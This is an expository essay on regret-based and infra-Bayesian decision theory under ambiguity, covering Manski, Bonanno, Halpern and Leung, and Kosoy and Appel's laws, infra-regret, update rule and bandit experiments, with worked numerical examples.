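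Manski (2008) defends the rule differently in *Partial Prescriptions For Decisions With Partial Knowledge*, noting that Chernoff reported a feeling about what a reasonable rule should do and never showed that minimax regret harms anybody's welfare. In Manski's view, a planner has to choose well from the options that actually exist, and what the planner would have chosen from a different list does not matter. He calls this actualist rationality in *Credible Planning under Uncertainty*, and complains that axioms about consistency have no connection to substantively good decisions. He accepts that minimax regret judges each option using the best result in each state as well as the option's own results, but he does not regard that as disqualifying.

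His farming example shows that an apparently inconsistent pattern of choices can be sensible. A farmer has three identical fields. The first can take corn or soy, the second soy or nothing, and the third corn or nothing. Per field, corn earns 2 in one state and loses 1 in the other, soy does the reverse, and an empty field earns 0. Suppose the farmer plants corn in the first field, soy in the second and nothing in the third. The farmer seems to prefer corn to soy, soy to nothing, and nothing to corn. Yet this plan earns 1 in both states, and no other plan dominates it. It also minimises the largest regret, at 3. The only other plan that does so makes the opposite choice in every field, which reverses all three apparent preferences.

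Manski's defence is convincing when nobody chose the list of options, but in public decisions somebody usually draws it up. The maker of B would profit from getting C onto the list, even knowing the planner will never choose C. A regulator who decides which doses or unlicensed drugs count as options also partly decides which one is chosen. A planner using minimax regret should at least report how the choice changes when doubtful options are removed.

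### Regret that nobody will feel

The official who has to answer for missing C must at some point learn that state 2 was true, which may never happen under permanent ambiguity. In *Minimax regret with imperfect ex-post knowledge of the state*, Bonanno (2021) objects that the usual criterion depends on the unstated assumption that the chooser learns the state afterwards. Bonanno treats regret as something a person experiences on learning that another choice would have been better.

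His version adds to each option a description of what the chooser would find out after taking it, in the form of groups of states that they could not tell apart. The regret of an option then follows in three steps:

1. Within a group, look for alternatives that do at least as well as the chosen option in every state of the group and better in at least one. If there are none, the chooser cannot know that they made a mistake, and the regret is zero.
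2. If there are some, the regret for that group is the largest amount by which any of them beats the chosen option in any state of the group.
3. The score of the option is its largest regret over all groups, and the chooser takes the option with the lowest score.

In his example the chooser learns only how much money the chosen option pays.

| Option | Pay in states 1, 2, 3 | Largest regret if the state becomes known | Largest regret if only the pay becomes known |
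|---|---|---|---|
| a1 | 10, 10, 2 | 20 | 5 |
| a2 | 1, 30, 1 | 9 | 9 |
| a3 | 4, 18, 7 | 12 | 12 |

The ordinary rule picks a2, while Bonanno's picks a1. In state 2, a1 pays 10 and a2 pays 30, so a person who chose a1 misses out on 20. But that person never learns of the loss, because a1 also pays 10 in state 1, where no option pays more.

This has experimental support as a description of how people choose. Bonanno cites an experiment by Richard Larrick and Terry Boles in which recruits negotiated a signing bonus. Recruits who would learn the value of their best alternative only if the negotiation failed were more willing to accept a low offer than recruits who would learn it in any case.

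Minimax regret with Bonanno's measure can give a health service perverse advice. In the observational example, α lies in [0.30, 0.70] and β in [0.28, 0.88]. If everybody gets a, the service will observe α and never β. Since β could be as low as 0.28, the service can never know that b would have been better, so its regret by Bonanno's measure is zero. If everybody gets b and only 28 per cent recover, the service knows that a would have done better, and its regret is 0.42. A split reveals both recovery rates, so it can also produce regret. The criterion therefore gives everybody a and penalises the split for producing evidence. It also prefers a current treatment with a known cure rate of 0.5 to a new one whose rate lies in [0.45, 0.95]. If the chooser would learn nothing afterwards, every undominated option has zero regret and the criterion cannot choose between them.

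Manski uses "maximum regret" to mean a quantity of welfare, not an emotion: the most that a policy could fall short of the best one in any feasible state. If b would have cured a further 58 patients in every hundred, those patients are ill whether or not the service ever learns the reason. This definition is better for a planner acting on behalf of others, and it still holds if the ambiguity is never resolved. However, it means that the official's later embarrassment no longer supports menu dependence, so the planner has to rely on Manski's argument about the actual list of options.

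### Plans abandoned midway

That argument becomes harder to apply when a decision has several stages, because the list gets shorter as the planner goes along. Halpern and Leung's 2013 paper gives the example of a person choosing a restaurant. The person is allergic either to MSG or to basil and does not know which. All the Italian dishes contain basil, the Chinese stir-fry contains MSG, and plain rice is safe but dull. The choice has two stages:

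- Go to the Italian restaurant and eat there.
- Go to the Chinese restaurant, and once there order either stir-fry or rice.

The payoffs below reproduce the regrets in the paper.

| Plan | Welfare if allergic to MSG, to basil | Largest regret before setting out | Largest regret at the Chinese restaurant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italian | 5, −3 | 6 | |
| Chinese, stir-fry | −2, 3 | 7 | 2 |
| Chinese, rice | 0, 0 | 5 | 3 |

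The person sets out for the Chinese restaurant intending to order rice. On arrival, the Italian meal is no longer available, so the best possible welfare for someone allergic to MSG falls from 5 to 0. The regret of stir-fry drops to 2, and the person orders it. They learned nothing on the way, yet they end up with the plan that had the largest regret of the three at the start.

A person who foresees this knows they won't carry out the rice plan, so they choose between the other two. They go to the Italian restaurant, and their largest regret is 6 instead of the 5 they would have had by sticking to the rice plan.

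In *Minimizing Regret in Dynamic Decision Problems*, Halpern and Leung (2015) consider another remedy, which is to keep counting options that are no longer available. If the Italian meal still counts at the Chinese restaurant, the regrets remain 7 for stir-fry and 5 for rice, and the person orders the rice. They prove that this prevents all such reversals when the chooser learns nothing new, because every plan keeps its original regret and the best plan remains the best among those still possible. In their example, a student plans to play today and study tomorrow, but plays again when tomorrow comes. If the student still counts the lost option of studying on both days, they stick to the plan.

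The remedy fits badly with Manski's defence of menu dependence. He asked the planner to consider only the options that exist, but consistency here requires measuring regret against a meal that nobody can order any more. The planner could instead commit at the start to a plan for the whole evening, if that commitment can be made binding.

Keeping lost options in the comparison is not enough when the chooser learns something. In the earlier choice between 0.4 for certain and a bet that pays 1 on heads, a maximin chooser would pay not to hear whether the coin matched a hidden card (heads with red, tails with black). A chooser who minimises the largest expected regret does not have this problem, because they would choose the bet before hearing and stick with it afterwards. But suppose the probability of red, r, runs only from 0.1 to 0.5.

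Before the chooser hears whether the coin matches the card, a plan to bet either way has an expected regret of 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2. A plan to take the 0.4 after a match and bet otherwise has an expected regret of 0.5r, which can be as high as 0.25. So the chooser plans to bet either way. Then they hear that the coin matches the card, and the probability of heads is now r. The largest expected regret is now 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36 for betting and 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30 for taking the 0.4. The chooser therefore abandons the plan and takes the 0.4, although the options have not changed.

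The chooser is consistent again if the set of distributions is rectangular, a condition that Larry Epstein and Martin Schneider introduced for maximin in 2003. A rectangular set contains every combination of one distribution's probabilities for the news with other distributions' conditional probabilities after each piece of news. Here the chooser would have to allow r to differ between a match and a mismatch. Betting regardless would then have a maximum regret of 0.28, compared with 0.25 for the other plan, so the chooser would plan from the start to take the 0.4 after a match. The chance of heads would also range from 0.3 to 0.7, even though the chooser knows the coin is fair. Halpern and Leung extend the condition to their own rule and concede that rectangularity often fails in practice.

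### Weighted regret

Their rule addresses a different weakness, which is that a chooser with a set of distributions may not learn from evidence. In Halpern and Leung's 2013 example, a delivery robot carrying 1,000 cupcakes has fallen downstairs and broken either one or ten. Continuing the delivery is worth 10,000 if one is broken and −10,000 if ten are. Going back is worth 0. Checking the box first lowers the payoff by 4,999 but lets the robot then make the right decision. The largest possible regret is 4,999 for checking and 10,000 for each of the other options, so the robot checks.

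A passer-by truthfully reports that the first 100 cakes are intact, which is much more likely if one cake is broken than if ten are. The usual method conditions each distribution on this news separately, so one still assigns probability 1 to one broken cake and the other to ten. The regrets therefore don't change, and the robot would pay to check even after hearing that 990 cakes were fine.

Halpern and Leung give each distribution P a weight between 0 and 1 and score an option c by

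max over P of [weight(P) × expected regret of c under P].

After news E, the method conditions each distribution on E, multiplies its weight by the probability of E under that distribution, and rescales the weights so that the largest is 1. The news has a probability of 0.9 if one cake is broken and about 0.35 if ten are, so the weight on ten broken cakes falls from 1 to 0.39. The weighted regret of continuing is then about 3,900, less than the 4,999 for checking, so the robot continues. The rule is Bayesian if the set contains only one distribution, and it is minimax expected regret if all weights equal 1. If the observations come from a stable process, the weight concentrates on the distribution closest to the true one, and the rule approaches the Bayesian one. The method is unsuitable if the process might change between observations.

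Permanent ambiguity stops this learning. In the observational example, no records bear on x, so its possible values keep their relative weights forever. A planner who starts with equal weights learns the recovery rates that the study can reveal and then gives b to 58 per cent of patients, as before. A planner who halves the weight on every state in which b is better gives it to 41 per cent. No data will correct that weighting, just as no data would correct a Bayesian's prior on x.

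The paper also shows that a family of preferences, one for each list of options, satisfies ten axioms exactly when the rule produces it from some weighted set of distributions. The axioms include a preference for hedging, independence when the whole list is mixed with the same option, and the condition about options that are never the best. The unweighted rule needs a further axiom from Stoye. If a person is indifferent between a certain result and an uncertain option, this axiom requires them to be indifferent between either one and any mixture of the two, at least when the same results are possible in every state.

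One more axiom yields the updating method. It requires a person to prefer f to g after learning E exactly when, beforehand, they prefer "f if E, otherwise h" to "g if E, otherwise h". People can still abandon plans under this axiom because the comparison beforehand uses an altered list in which every option gives h outside E. In the restaurant example, the original list included the Italian meal. Halpern and Leung present that example as a problem for their own rule.

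Menu dependence also remains. If the robot is given a fourth option with twice the gains and losses of continuing, it prefers continuing to checking, although it does not take the new option. Weights also do not help with the coin and the card. A match has a probability of one half whatever r is, so the weights do not change and the chooser still abandons the plan. The infra-Bayesian update instead keeps a record of what the agent would have received had the news been different.

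## What does an infra-Bayesian agent do about features it can never learn?

Infra-Bayesianism is a theory of how an agent should learn and act in a world too complicated for it to describe in full. Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician who works on AI alignment, and Alexander Appel, who posts online as Diffractor, introduced it in August 2020 in *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence*. Manski's planner faces permanent ambiguity because nobody can collect the missing data. Kosoy and Appel's agent faces it also because it lacks the computing power to work out what the world will do next.

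### An agent smaller than its world

A Bayesian learner starts with a prior over a list of hypotheses, each a complete description of how the world behaves. If the prior gives the true description any nonzero probability, the learner's predictions eventually match what happens. Learning theorists say that such a prior contains a grain of truth.

An agent in the real world can't expect its prior to contain an exact model of that world. The world includes the agent's own computer and everything else, so simulating it exactly would take more computation than the agent has. Other agents cause the same problem even in a simple game. *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (Kosoy and Pathak, 2026) describes Alice and Bob playing repeatedly, each assuming that the other's strategy belongs to some class. A strategy that does well against the whole class may itself lie outside it. So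 if Bob learns well, he may end up with a strategy that Alice's hypotheses don't include.

A prior without a grain of truth can still give decent predictions, but it can also fail forever. Gelb (2025), in *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment*, considers a learner who watches a series of coin tosses and assumes that the coin has a fixed bias, with every bias equally likely. After h heads in n tosses, the learner's probability of heads on the next toss is (h + 1)/(n + 2), which is Laplace's formula. If heads and tails simply alternate, this settles at one half, which is a fair approximation. But suppose the coin lands heads once, tails twice, heads four times, tails eight times and so on. The formula then gives heads a probability of exactly 2/3 at the end of every run of heads and about 1/3 at the end of every run of tails. A longer run of the opposite result always follows,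 so the learner is wrong for longer each time.

### Laws

Kosoy and Appel's remedy is to let a hypothesis describe part of the world and leave the rest open. For example, the hypothesis "every second toss lands heads" restricts half of the tosses and allows anything on the others. An agent can check it and win bets on the restricted tosses without modeling the others.

Infra-Bayesian writers call such a hypothesis a law. In the simplest setting, the agent chooses an action in each round and sees an outcome, which determines its reward. A law assigns each action a credal set of distributions over outcomes. After the agent acts, nature picks any distribution from that action's set, and the outcome is drawn from it. Nature may pick differently in every round and may respond to anything the agent has done before. We can require the set to be closed and convex without loss of generality, because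 adding all mixtures of its distributions doesn't change the lowest expected reward.

*Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (Kosoy, 2024) gives the example of a city that sets its traffic lights every day. One road leads to the beach, another leads to the cinema, and a third crosses both. The average traffic on the crossing road is steady, and so is the average number of residents who go out. How those residents divide between beach and cinema depends on the weather, the films and the lights, and may follow no pattern. Each law in this example specifies the two averages and leaves the division open.

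Suppose that 1,000 drivers a day use the crossing road, that 1,000 residents go out, and that the lights repeat every 60 seconds. A driver who faces a light that is red for r of those seconds waits r²/120 seconds on average. The best guarantee comes from making the residents' light red for 40 seconds at both crossings. The total waiting time is then

1,000 × 40²/120 + 2 × 1,000 × 20²/120 = 20,000 seconds a day,

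however the residents divide. If one of the residents' lights were red for longer than the other, nature could send everybody that way. The averages matter a great deal to this plan. If the city learned that only 250 drivers used the crossing road, it would cut the residents' red light to 20 seconds.

The city is also uncertain about the averages, but it can learn them by counting cars. In Kosoy's summary, the theory "assumes the worst only of that which is not only unknown but unknowable". The agent learns which law holds and plans for the worst case that law allows.

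In Gelb's second example, a powerful predictor, Omega, has two yes-or-no questions, each equally likely to have either answer, and asks the agent one of them. A correct bet wins $1.10 and a wrong one loses $1. Bob, a Bayesian, assumes that Omega's choice of question has nothing to do with his answers, so he takes the bet. But Omega knows what he would answer and asks a question he would get wrong if there is one. Bob would be right about both only a quarter of the time, so he loses 0.75 × 1 − 0.25 × 1.10 = 47.5 cents a round on average. Ingrid, an infra-Bayesian, has a credal set that contains every way Omega might choose. Her worst case is negative whatever she answers, so she declines. A Bayesian who suspected Omega of this would also decline, but Bob cannot have an exact model of Omega because Omega has an exact model of him.

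### Measuring the shortfall

Write h(x) for the credal set that law h assigns to action x, and r for the reward. The value of the law is

V = max over x of [min over P in h(x) of the expected r under P].

This is the best average reward that somebody who knew the law could guarantee. Over T rounds, the infra-regret is

T × V − (expected total reward obtained),

where V is the value of the true law.

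If reward is minus the waiting time, V is −20,000 in the traffic example. Suppose that nine in ten residents choose the beach every day. A city that knew this could cut total waiting to about 17,000 seconds by holding the residents' light red for about 32 seconds at the beach crossing and 55 seconds at the cinema crossing. A city that keeps both lights at 40 seconds has a regret of about 3,000 seconds a day in Manski's sense, because a better action exists in the true state. Its infra-regret is zero, because it gets exactly the −20,000 that the law guarantees.

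This standard is higher than it looks because several laws can be true at once. Here, "1,000 residents go out" and "1,000 residents go out, nine in ten of them to the beach" are both true, and the second has the higher value. Appel and Kosoy (2025) point out in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* that an agent with low infra-regret under every law on its list will earn, on average, at least about as much as the most favourable true law guarantees. So the city eventually exploits the residents' taste for the beach if its list includes a law about it. If every law on the list leaves the division open, the guarantee can hold even if the city never notices that taste.

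Appel and Kosoy also explain why they do not require more of the learner. Learning theorists who allow for an adversary usually compare a learner with the best fixed plan in hindsight. When each decision involves many steps, in some problems every learner's shortfall from that plan grows exponentially with the number of steps. Infra-regret avoids this result because it compares the learner with a guarantee.

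An infra-Bayesian agent behaves differently depending on whether an unknown fact separates two laws or is left undetermined within one. The maximin planner who watched ten patients try a new drug never switched to it, whatever happened, because all the possible cure rates belonged to a single set of states. An infra-Bayesian can instead treat each cure rate as a separate law. If the old drug cures half of all patients and the new one cures 80 per cent, V is 0.8, and an agent that stays with the old drug incurs an infra-regret of 0.3 per patient. To keep infra-regret low under every law, it has to try the new drug. If the modeller puts all the cure rates into one law, V is 0.5, and an agent that never tries the new drug has an infra-regret of zero.

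For the health service that can only repeat its observational study, the laws differ in the rates they give for the records, and each law leaves the unseen shares x and y open. Once the service has learned the rates, V is 0.30, and it gives everybody treatment a, as the maximin planner did.

### Optimism between laws, pessimism within one

An agent learns successfully if its infra-regret grows more slowly than T, because the shortfall per round then shrinks towards zero. Kosoy's 2024 thesis gives an algorithm that achieves this by adapting a standard method for bandit problems, in which a learner chooses repeatedly among actions and sees only the result of the action it chose. The method works as follows:

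1. Keep the set of laws that fit the observations so far. At the start, this is every law on the list.
2. Find the law in the set with the highest value V, and take the action that achieves it.
3. Repeat that action and average the outcomes until the average is precise enough to rule out a substantial part of the set.
4. Discard the laws that lie further from the average than sampling error would explain, and return to step 2.

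The algorithm is optimistic between laws, because it acts on the most favourable one that still fits, but pessimistic within each law, because V is a worst-case value. The traffic department would start by assuming that almost nobody drives, set the lights for that, count the cars and revise.

Optimism is safe here because a favourable but false law does little harm until the evidence contradicts it. With high probability, the true law stays in the set, so the most favourable law in the set has a value at least as high as the true law's. The agent earns at least the favourable law's value as long as the average outcome is one that law allows, and it can discard the law once the outcomes depart from it. Kosoy proves that infra-regret then grows like √T, up to logarithmic factors.

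The constant in front of √T grows with the square of the number of unknown quantities in a law, though Appel and Kosoy later improved this to linear growth. The constant also grows when the outcomes that a law allows barely touch the edge of the set of possible outcomes, because a small error about the law can then greatly change the worst case.

The theorem covers laws that put equations on the average outcome, such as "1,000 residents go out". Kosoy reports that laws with only inequalities on the expected reward often give poor bounds. Manski's ranges for a recovery rate are inequalities of this kind. The difficulty goes away when there are few treatments, because the agent can use existing adversarial bandit algorithms. It matters when the agent has a continuous range of options.

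A bound on infra-regret does not limit how much computation a learner needs. Kosoy and Pathak find a case in which the computation grows only polynomially with the size of the problem and the number of rounds. Actions and outcomes are points in two balls, the reward is linear in both, and each law is a set of linear equations linking the action to the average outcome. Instead of starting with every law and discarding some, their learner starts with a small set of average outcomes that it treats as possible and enlarges the set when it is surprised, so it never has to learn about possibilities that nature does not use.

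The simpler of their two algorithms plays one action for a block of n rounds and then checks whether the average outcome lies in the set:

- If it does, the block has cost at most about √n, because averaging n outcomes leaves an error of about 1/√n in each round.
- If it does not, the block may have cost as much as n. But the set then grows by a constant factor, which can happen only about log n times.

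Up to logarithmic factors, the total infra-regret over T rounds is n + T/√n. Setting n to T^(2/3) makes this about T^(2/3), or 10,000 for a million rounds. The better algorithm ends a block as soon as the running average strays too far, and its infra-regret is about √T, or 1,000 for a million rounds. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra found that improvement when Kosoy and Pathak gave it their notes. No learner can improve on √T by more than logarithmic factors, because ordinary linear bandits are a special case and have that lower bound.

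Small changes to the setting make the problem NP-hard, which computer scientists take as strong evidence that no fast algorithm exists. This happens if the outcomes form a simplex (the shape made by all the probability distributions over a finite list of results), if the actions form a general polytope, or if the equations multiply three unknown quantities together instead of two. In these cases, finding the best action is hard even for an agent that knows the true law. Kosoy and Pathak also construct a problem in which finding the best action is easy but learning is still hard.

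These limits exclude cases a doctor would care about. In another of Kosoy's examples, a patient has three possible symptoms, and every month a doctor sets the doses of several drugs. The chance of symptom A depends on the doses and on a fixed trait of the patient. The chance of symptom C depends on the doses, on further fixed traits, and on which of the other two symptoms are present. Symptom B follows no known pattern and may depend on the patient's whole history. The doctor can learn the patient's traits but must plan for the worst about B. Kosoy's theorem guarantees infra-regret of order √T here. But the fast algorithm does not apply, because the outcome is one of eight combinations of symptoms and the distributions over outcomes therefore form a simplex.

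Appel and Kosoy extend the √T results to problems with several steps in each round, such as controlling a robot that can predict how objects move but not what the people around it will do. They leave open whether any polynomial-time algorithm can match their bound in this setting.

### Carrying forward what might have been

An agent with a credal set must revise it partway through a decision that has several stages. In Seidenfeld's example, a hidden card is red with probability between 0.1 and 0.9. A maximin chooser prefers a bet on a fair coin to a sure payoff of 0.4, but would pay not to hear whether the coin matches the card (heads with red, tails with black).

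The infra-Bayesian update avoids this by keeping two things for each distribution in the set: how probable it made the news, and how much reward it expected from the branches that the news has ruled out. Suppose the person hears that the coin and card match, and would have kept the bet if they had not matched. For a given r, the totals are

- keep the bet: 0.5 × r + 0.5 × (1 − r) = 0.5,
- take the 0.4: 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × (1 − r), which is 0.25 when r is 0.9.

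The second half of each sum comes from the mismatch that did not happen. Keeping the bet has the better worst case, as it did before the news, so the person has no reason to pay to avoid hearing the news.

In general, the agent stores a list of pairs (m, b), where m is a distribution that need not add up to 1 and b is a number. A pair values a plan with reward f at m(f) + b, where m(f) is the sum of f weighted by m, and the agent ranks plans by the lowest value over all the pairs. When the news L arrives, each pair changes to

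(m restricted to L, b + the reward that m expected outside L).

The agent then rescales the list so that a reward of 0 everywhere has value 0 and a reward of 1 everywhere has value 1. Rescaling subtracts one constant from every plan's value and divides the result by another, so their ranking stays the same. If the list contains a single pair, b adds the same amount to every plan, and the procedure reduces to Bayes' rule.

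Kosoy and Appel's 2020 introduction motivates the rule with another coin. The agent sees a fair coin land, says "heads" or "tails", and receives a reward that depends on which of two environments it is in. In COPY, it gets 1 for naming the side that came up and 0 otherwise. In REVERSE HEADS, it gets 0.5 after tails whatever it says, but after heads it gets 1 for saying "tails" and 0 for saying "heads". It assigns no probability to either environment. Among plans that do not randomise, always saying "tails" is best because it guarantees an expected reward of at least 0.5, whereas naming the side that came up guarantees only 0.25.

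Suppose the coin lands heads. Saying "heads" then earns 1 in COPY and 0 in REVERSE HEADS, while saying "tails" earns 0 in COPY and 1 in REVERSE HEADS. Heads had probability one half in both environments, so an update that ignored the tails branch would leave the agent indifferent between the two answers. The table also includes what the agent would have earned after tails.

| Environment | Carried over from the tails branch | Total if it says "heads" | Total if it says "tails" |
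|---|---|---|---|
| COPY | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| REVERSE HEADS | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| Worst case | | 0.25 | 0.5 |

The agent says "tails", as it had planned. The rule works in general because each total equals the value of the whole plan before the coin landed, so learning the result cannot change the ranking. Halpern and Leung tried to prevent abandoned plans by continuing to measure regret against options that were no longer available, but this failed once the chooser learned something. The update used here works in that situation.

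Consistency makes the agent's beliefs after an observation depend on its goals and on what it would have done in the other branch, because both determine b. A Bayesian can revise probabilities without consulting goals, so two Bayesians with different goals can share the same probabilities. An infra-Bayesian with a list of several pairs cannot separate beliefs from goals. The update also reproduces the plan that looked best at the start, so the agent is no more sensitive to data than that plan was. Savage's complaint about maximin therefore still applies inside a single law.

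### Two arms and a trap

The first working agents of this kind appeared in 2026. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) describes one for problems with finitely many outcomes and no lasting changes to the environment. The program stores only the corner points of the agent's set, since only those can determine the worst case. With a single point in the set, it made the same choices as a Bayesian agent in four test problems.

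The next test had two arms, each paying 1 or 0. The chance of a payment lay in [0.3, 0.7] for arm 1 and in [0.4, 0.8] for arm 2, and an unknown mechanism could reset both chances before every pull. The infra-Bayesian agent pulls arm 2 forever because its worst-case chance is 0.4, compared with 0.3 for arm 1. It would keep pulling arm 2 even if arm 1 kept paying more. Aryal and colleagues defend this by arguing that the mechanism might make arm 1 look attractive, then lower its chance of paying as soon as the agent pulls it.

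Aryal and colleagues compare the agent with Bayesians who are certain of one extreme combination of the arms' possible reward chances. A Bayesian who is sure that the chances are 0.7 for arm 1 and 0.4 for arm 2 pulls arm 1, and has an expected regret of 0.5 a round if they are really 0.3 and 0.8. The infra-Bayesian agent pulls arm 2, so its expected regret is at most 0.3 a round. This is a weak comparison because, as they acknowledge, a Bayesian with an even prior expects 0.5 from arm 1 and 0.6 from arm 2 and also pulls arm 2, while a planner who minimises the largest regret would send three pulls in eight to arm 1.

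Suppose the true chances stay at 0.7 and 0.4 for 1,000 rounds. The agent collects about 400 and could have had 700, yet its infra-regret is zero because V is 0.4. It never switches because the experiment gave it a single law, so it had nothing to learn. An agent can switch arms and still have low infra-regret. Kosoy and Pathak note that with finitely many arms, Exp3, an algorithm designed for adversarial bandits, keeps infra-regret to about √T. Exp3 competes with the best single arm in hindsight, so it would drift towards arm 1 if that arm kept giving higher rewards, though it would lose some reward while exploring.

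In the second experiment, the agent could learn which of two arms was better. One gave a reward of 1 with probability 0.7, and the other with probability 0.3. The world was also either safe or risky, and in a risky world the 0.7 arm occasionally lost the agent 1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent had an ordinary prior over which arm was better, but no probability for whether the world was risky. The Bayesian agents had a prior for both. The agents in the table always take the action with the highest value, and regret is measured against the best policy for someone who knows the true world.

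| Chance that the world is risky | Agent | Runs with a catastrophe | Median regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99 per cent | Infra-Bayesian | 4 per cent | 9.6 |
| 99 per cent | Bayesian, correct prior | 4 per cent | 9.6 |
| 99 per cent | Bayesian who thinks the chance is 1 per cent | 65 per cent | 609.6 |
| 1 per cent | Infra-Bayesian | 0 per cent | 39.6 |
| 1 per cent | Bayesian, correct prior | 1.5 per cent | 0.4 |

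The infra-Bayesian agent did as well in risky worlds as a Bayesian who knew the odds, and far better than one who was badly wrong about them. When worlds were mostly safe, its median regret was 39.6, about a hundred times the Bayesian's. Each pull of the poorer arm adds 0.4 to regret in a safe world, so this is equivalent to 99 such pulls. In effect, the agent found out which arm was better and then avoided it for the rest of the run. The median excludes the one world in a hundred that is risky, where a Bayesian with this prior typically loses about 600. Those losses add only about 6 to the Bayesian's average regret, so the infra-Bayesian agent still does much worse on average.

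The figures also indicate how wrong a prior must be before caution helps. Pulling the trapped arm gives an average regret of 9.6, which implies a 1 per cent chance of catastrophe per pull. If an agent thinks the world is risky with probability q, it values the better arm at 0.7 − 10q and the other arm at 0.3. A Bayesian therefore starts out avoiding the better arm whenever q exceeds 4 per cent. The Bayesian who did badly had set q at 1 per cent when the true probability was 99 per cent.

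Data could reveal whether the world is safe, unlike how the residents divide between beach and cinema. An agent could learn whether it is safe by pulling the better arm a few hundred times, at the risk of losing 1,000 or more. Aryal and colleagues' agent never took that risk, because its hypothesis left the question open. This is reasonable in runs of about 100 rounds, since a cautious agent loses at most 40 in a safe world. Over 100,000 rounds in a safe world, it would lose 40,000, as much as in forty catastrophes. If the modellers had made "safe" and "risky" separate laws, V in a safe world would have been 0.7, and an agent with low infra-regret would have had to test the better arm.

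## Does planning for the worst make an infra-Bayesian agent behave strangely?

An agent that avoids the better arm for 100,000 rounds loses a lot of reward, but its reason is easy to understand. Critics of infra-Bayesianism have looked for cases that are harder to excuse, where an agent plans for the worst about something it never learns and behaves in ways that seem foolish or even monstrous.

### The meteor

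Suppose a meteor might hit an agent's city before evening. The agent can spend the day saying goodbye to its friends or carry on with its ordinary plans.

| | Meteor strikes | No meteor |
|---|---|---|
| Goodbyes | 2 | 5 |
| Ordinary plans | 0 | 10 |

If the agent has no probability for the strike and follows maximin, it compares 2 with 0 and says its goodbyes. It will do the same every day after that, as long as it considers the next day's meteor an open question.

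An agent that uses minimax regret behaves more normally. Ordinary plans have a regret of 2 if the meteor strikes, and goodbyes have a regret of 5 if it doesn't. If the agent spends a share w of the day on ordinary plans and the rest on goodbyes, its regret is 2w if the meteor strikes and 5(1 − w) if it doesn't. The larger of these is smallest when they are equal, so the agent spends five sevenths of the day on ordinary plans, and its largest regret is about 1.4. It spends the other two sevenths of every day on goodbyes, whether the chance of a strike is one in ten or one in a billion.

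The infra-Bayesian reply is that the critic has described an agent with only one law, which leaves the meteor completely open. An infra-Bayesian agent normally has several laws and a prior over them. It scores an option c by

sum over laws h of [weight(h) × worst-case expected reward of c under h].

Suppose the agent puts 95 per cent of the weight on a law under which no meteor strikes and 5 per cent on a law that leaves the strike open. Ordinary plans score 0.95 × 10 + 0.05 × 0 = 9.5, and saying goodbye scores 0.95 × 5 + 0.05 × 2 = 4.85. The agent carries on as usual unless the second law has more than 5/7 of the weight. It will still take precautions that lose little on a normal day. If phoning its parents lowers its score by 0.04 on a normal day and raises it by 1 if the meteor strikes, phoning loses 0.95 × 0.04 = 0.038 and gains 0.05 × 1 = 0.05, so the agent makes the call.

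A law under which everybody dies whatever the agent does not affect the agent's choice, because it adds the same amount to every option's score. The same is true of a law under which everything goes wonderfully whatever the agent does.

Another critic worried that an agent might destroy resources so that nature could not use them against it. If nature can do more harm under one law when more energy is available, burning the energy improves the worst case. With a weight of 95 per cent on the normal law and 5 per cent on the hostile one, the agent burns it only if the gain under the hostile law is more than 19 times the loss under the normal one. That is reassuring for small stakes but less so if the hostile law allows everyone to die. The critic compared this to Pascal's mugging, in which a tiny probability of an enormous harm determines a choice. A Bayesian with the same weights and stakes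 would have the same problem.

The agent behaves sensibly in these cases because of the weights it gives its laws. If the meteor is due this evening, no experience will correct those weights, so the 95 per cent is as untested as a Bayesian planner's belief about how those who took a would have done on b.

### Betting on someone else's choices

An agent watches a sequence of 0s and 1s. The even-numbered digits come from a fair coin. Another agent, too complicated to model, chooses the odd-numbered digits, and the first agent has a hunch that the second slightly prefers 1. A Bayesian who puts the probability of 1 at 55 per cent would accept an even-money bet on it. An infra-Bayesian agent whose only law leaves the odd digits open won't bet on them at any odds, because in the worst case it loses its stake. The critic who raised this case thought that an ordinarily cautious agent would make a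 small bet, but that an infra-Bayesian agent that described its ignorance honestly would not.

The reply is again to add a law. Suppose the agent also considers a law under which each odd digit is 1 with probability at least 0.55, and that it can bet a dollar at even odds on every odd digit. It can bet on 1 every time and stop for good if it is ever 40 dollars down. If the new law is false, the agent loses at most 40 dollars. If the new law is true, the agent gains at least 10 cents a bet on average, and the chance that it ever has to stop is at most (0.45/0.55)⁴⁰, or about one in 3,000. Over a million digits, this agent has low infra-regret under both laws.

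This result depends mostly on repetition. For a single bet, the agent must rely on its weights. If q is the weight on the hunch, the bet scores 0.1q − (1 − q), which is positive only if q is above about 91 per cent. So an agent that thinks the hunch is probably right still declines the bet if it gives more than about 9 per cent weight to a law that leaves the digit open.

If reward is proportional to money and the agent's belief is a credal set, the agent should also stake either everything or nothing on a single bet. Partial bets require the more general lists of pairs that the infra-Bayesian update uses, in which the weights need not add up to 1. For example, suppose a list has one pair that puts a weight of 3 on the digit 0 and another that puts a weight of 1 on the digit 1. An agent with 50 cents that stakes x on 1 at even odds values the bet at the lower of 3(0.5 − x) and 0.5 + x, which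 is highest when x is 25 cents.

But the critic asked what fact about the world the 3 and the 1 represent. Using a credal set means claiming that the true distribution is somewhere inside it, while weights chosen to produce a sensible-looking bet do not obviously correspond to any such claim. The answer was that such a weighted list guarantees a level of reward that varies with the true distribution, so it describes a property that distributions can have to different degrees. This gives the weights a meaning but does not help an agent choose them.

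### The hot stove

People learn that a hot stove burns without modeling everything else, and infra-Bayesian writers want their agents to learn the same way. *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* (Matolcsi, 2023) argues that low infra-regret does not guarantee even this kind of learning.

Kosoy's reply to Matolcsi illustrates the mechanism with a small example. Each day an agent can touch the stove, for a loss of 0.1, or leave it alone. The rest of the day then goes well, for no loss, or badly, for a loss of 1. Under the agent's law, the stove always burns, but the rest of the day can go either way. In the worst case every day goes badly, so the lowest loss the agent can guarantee is 1 a day, which it achieves by never touching the stove.

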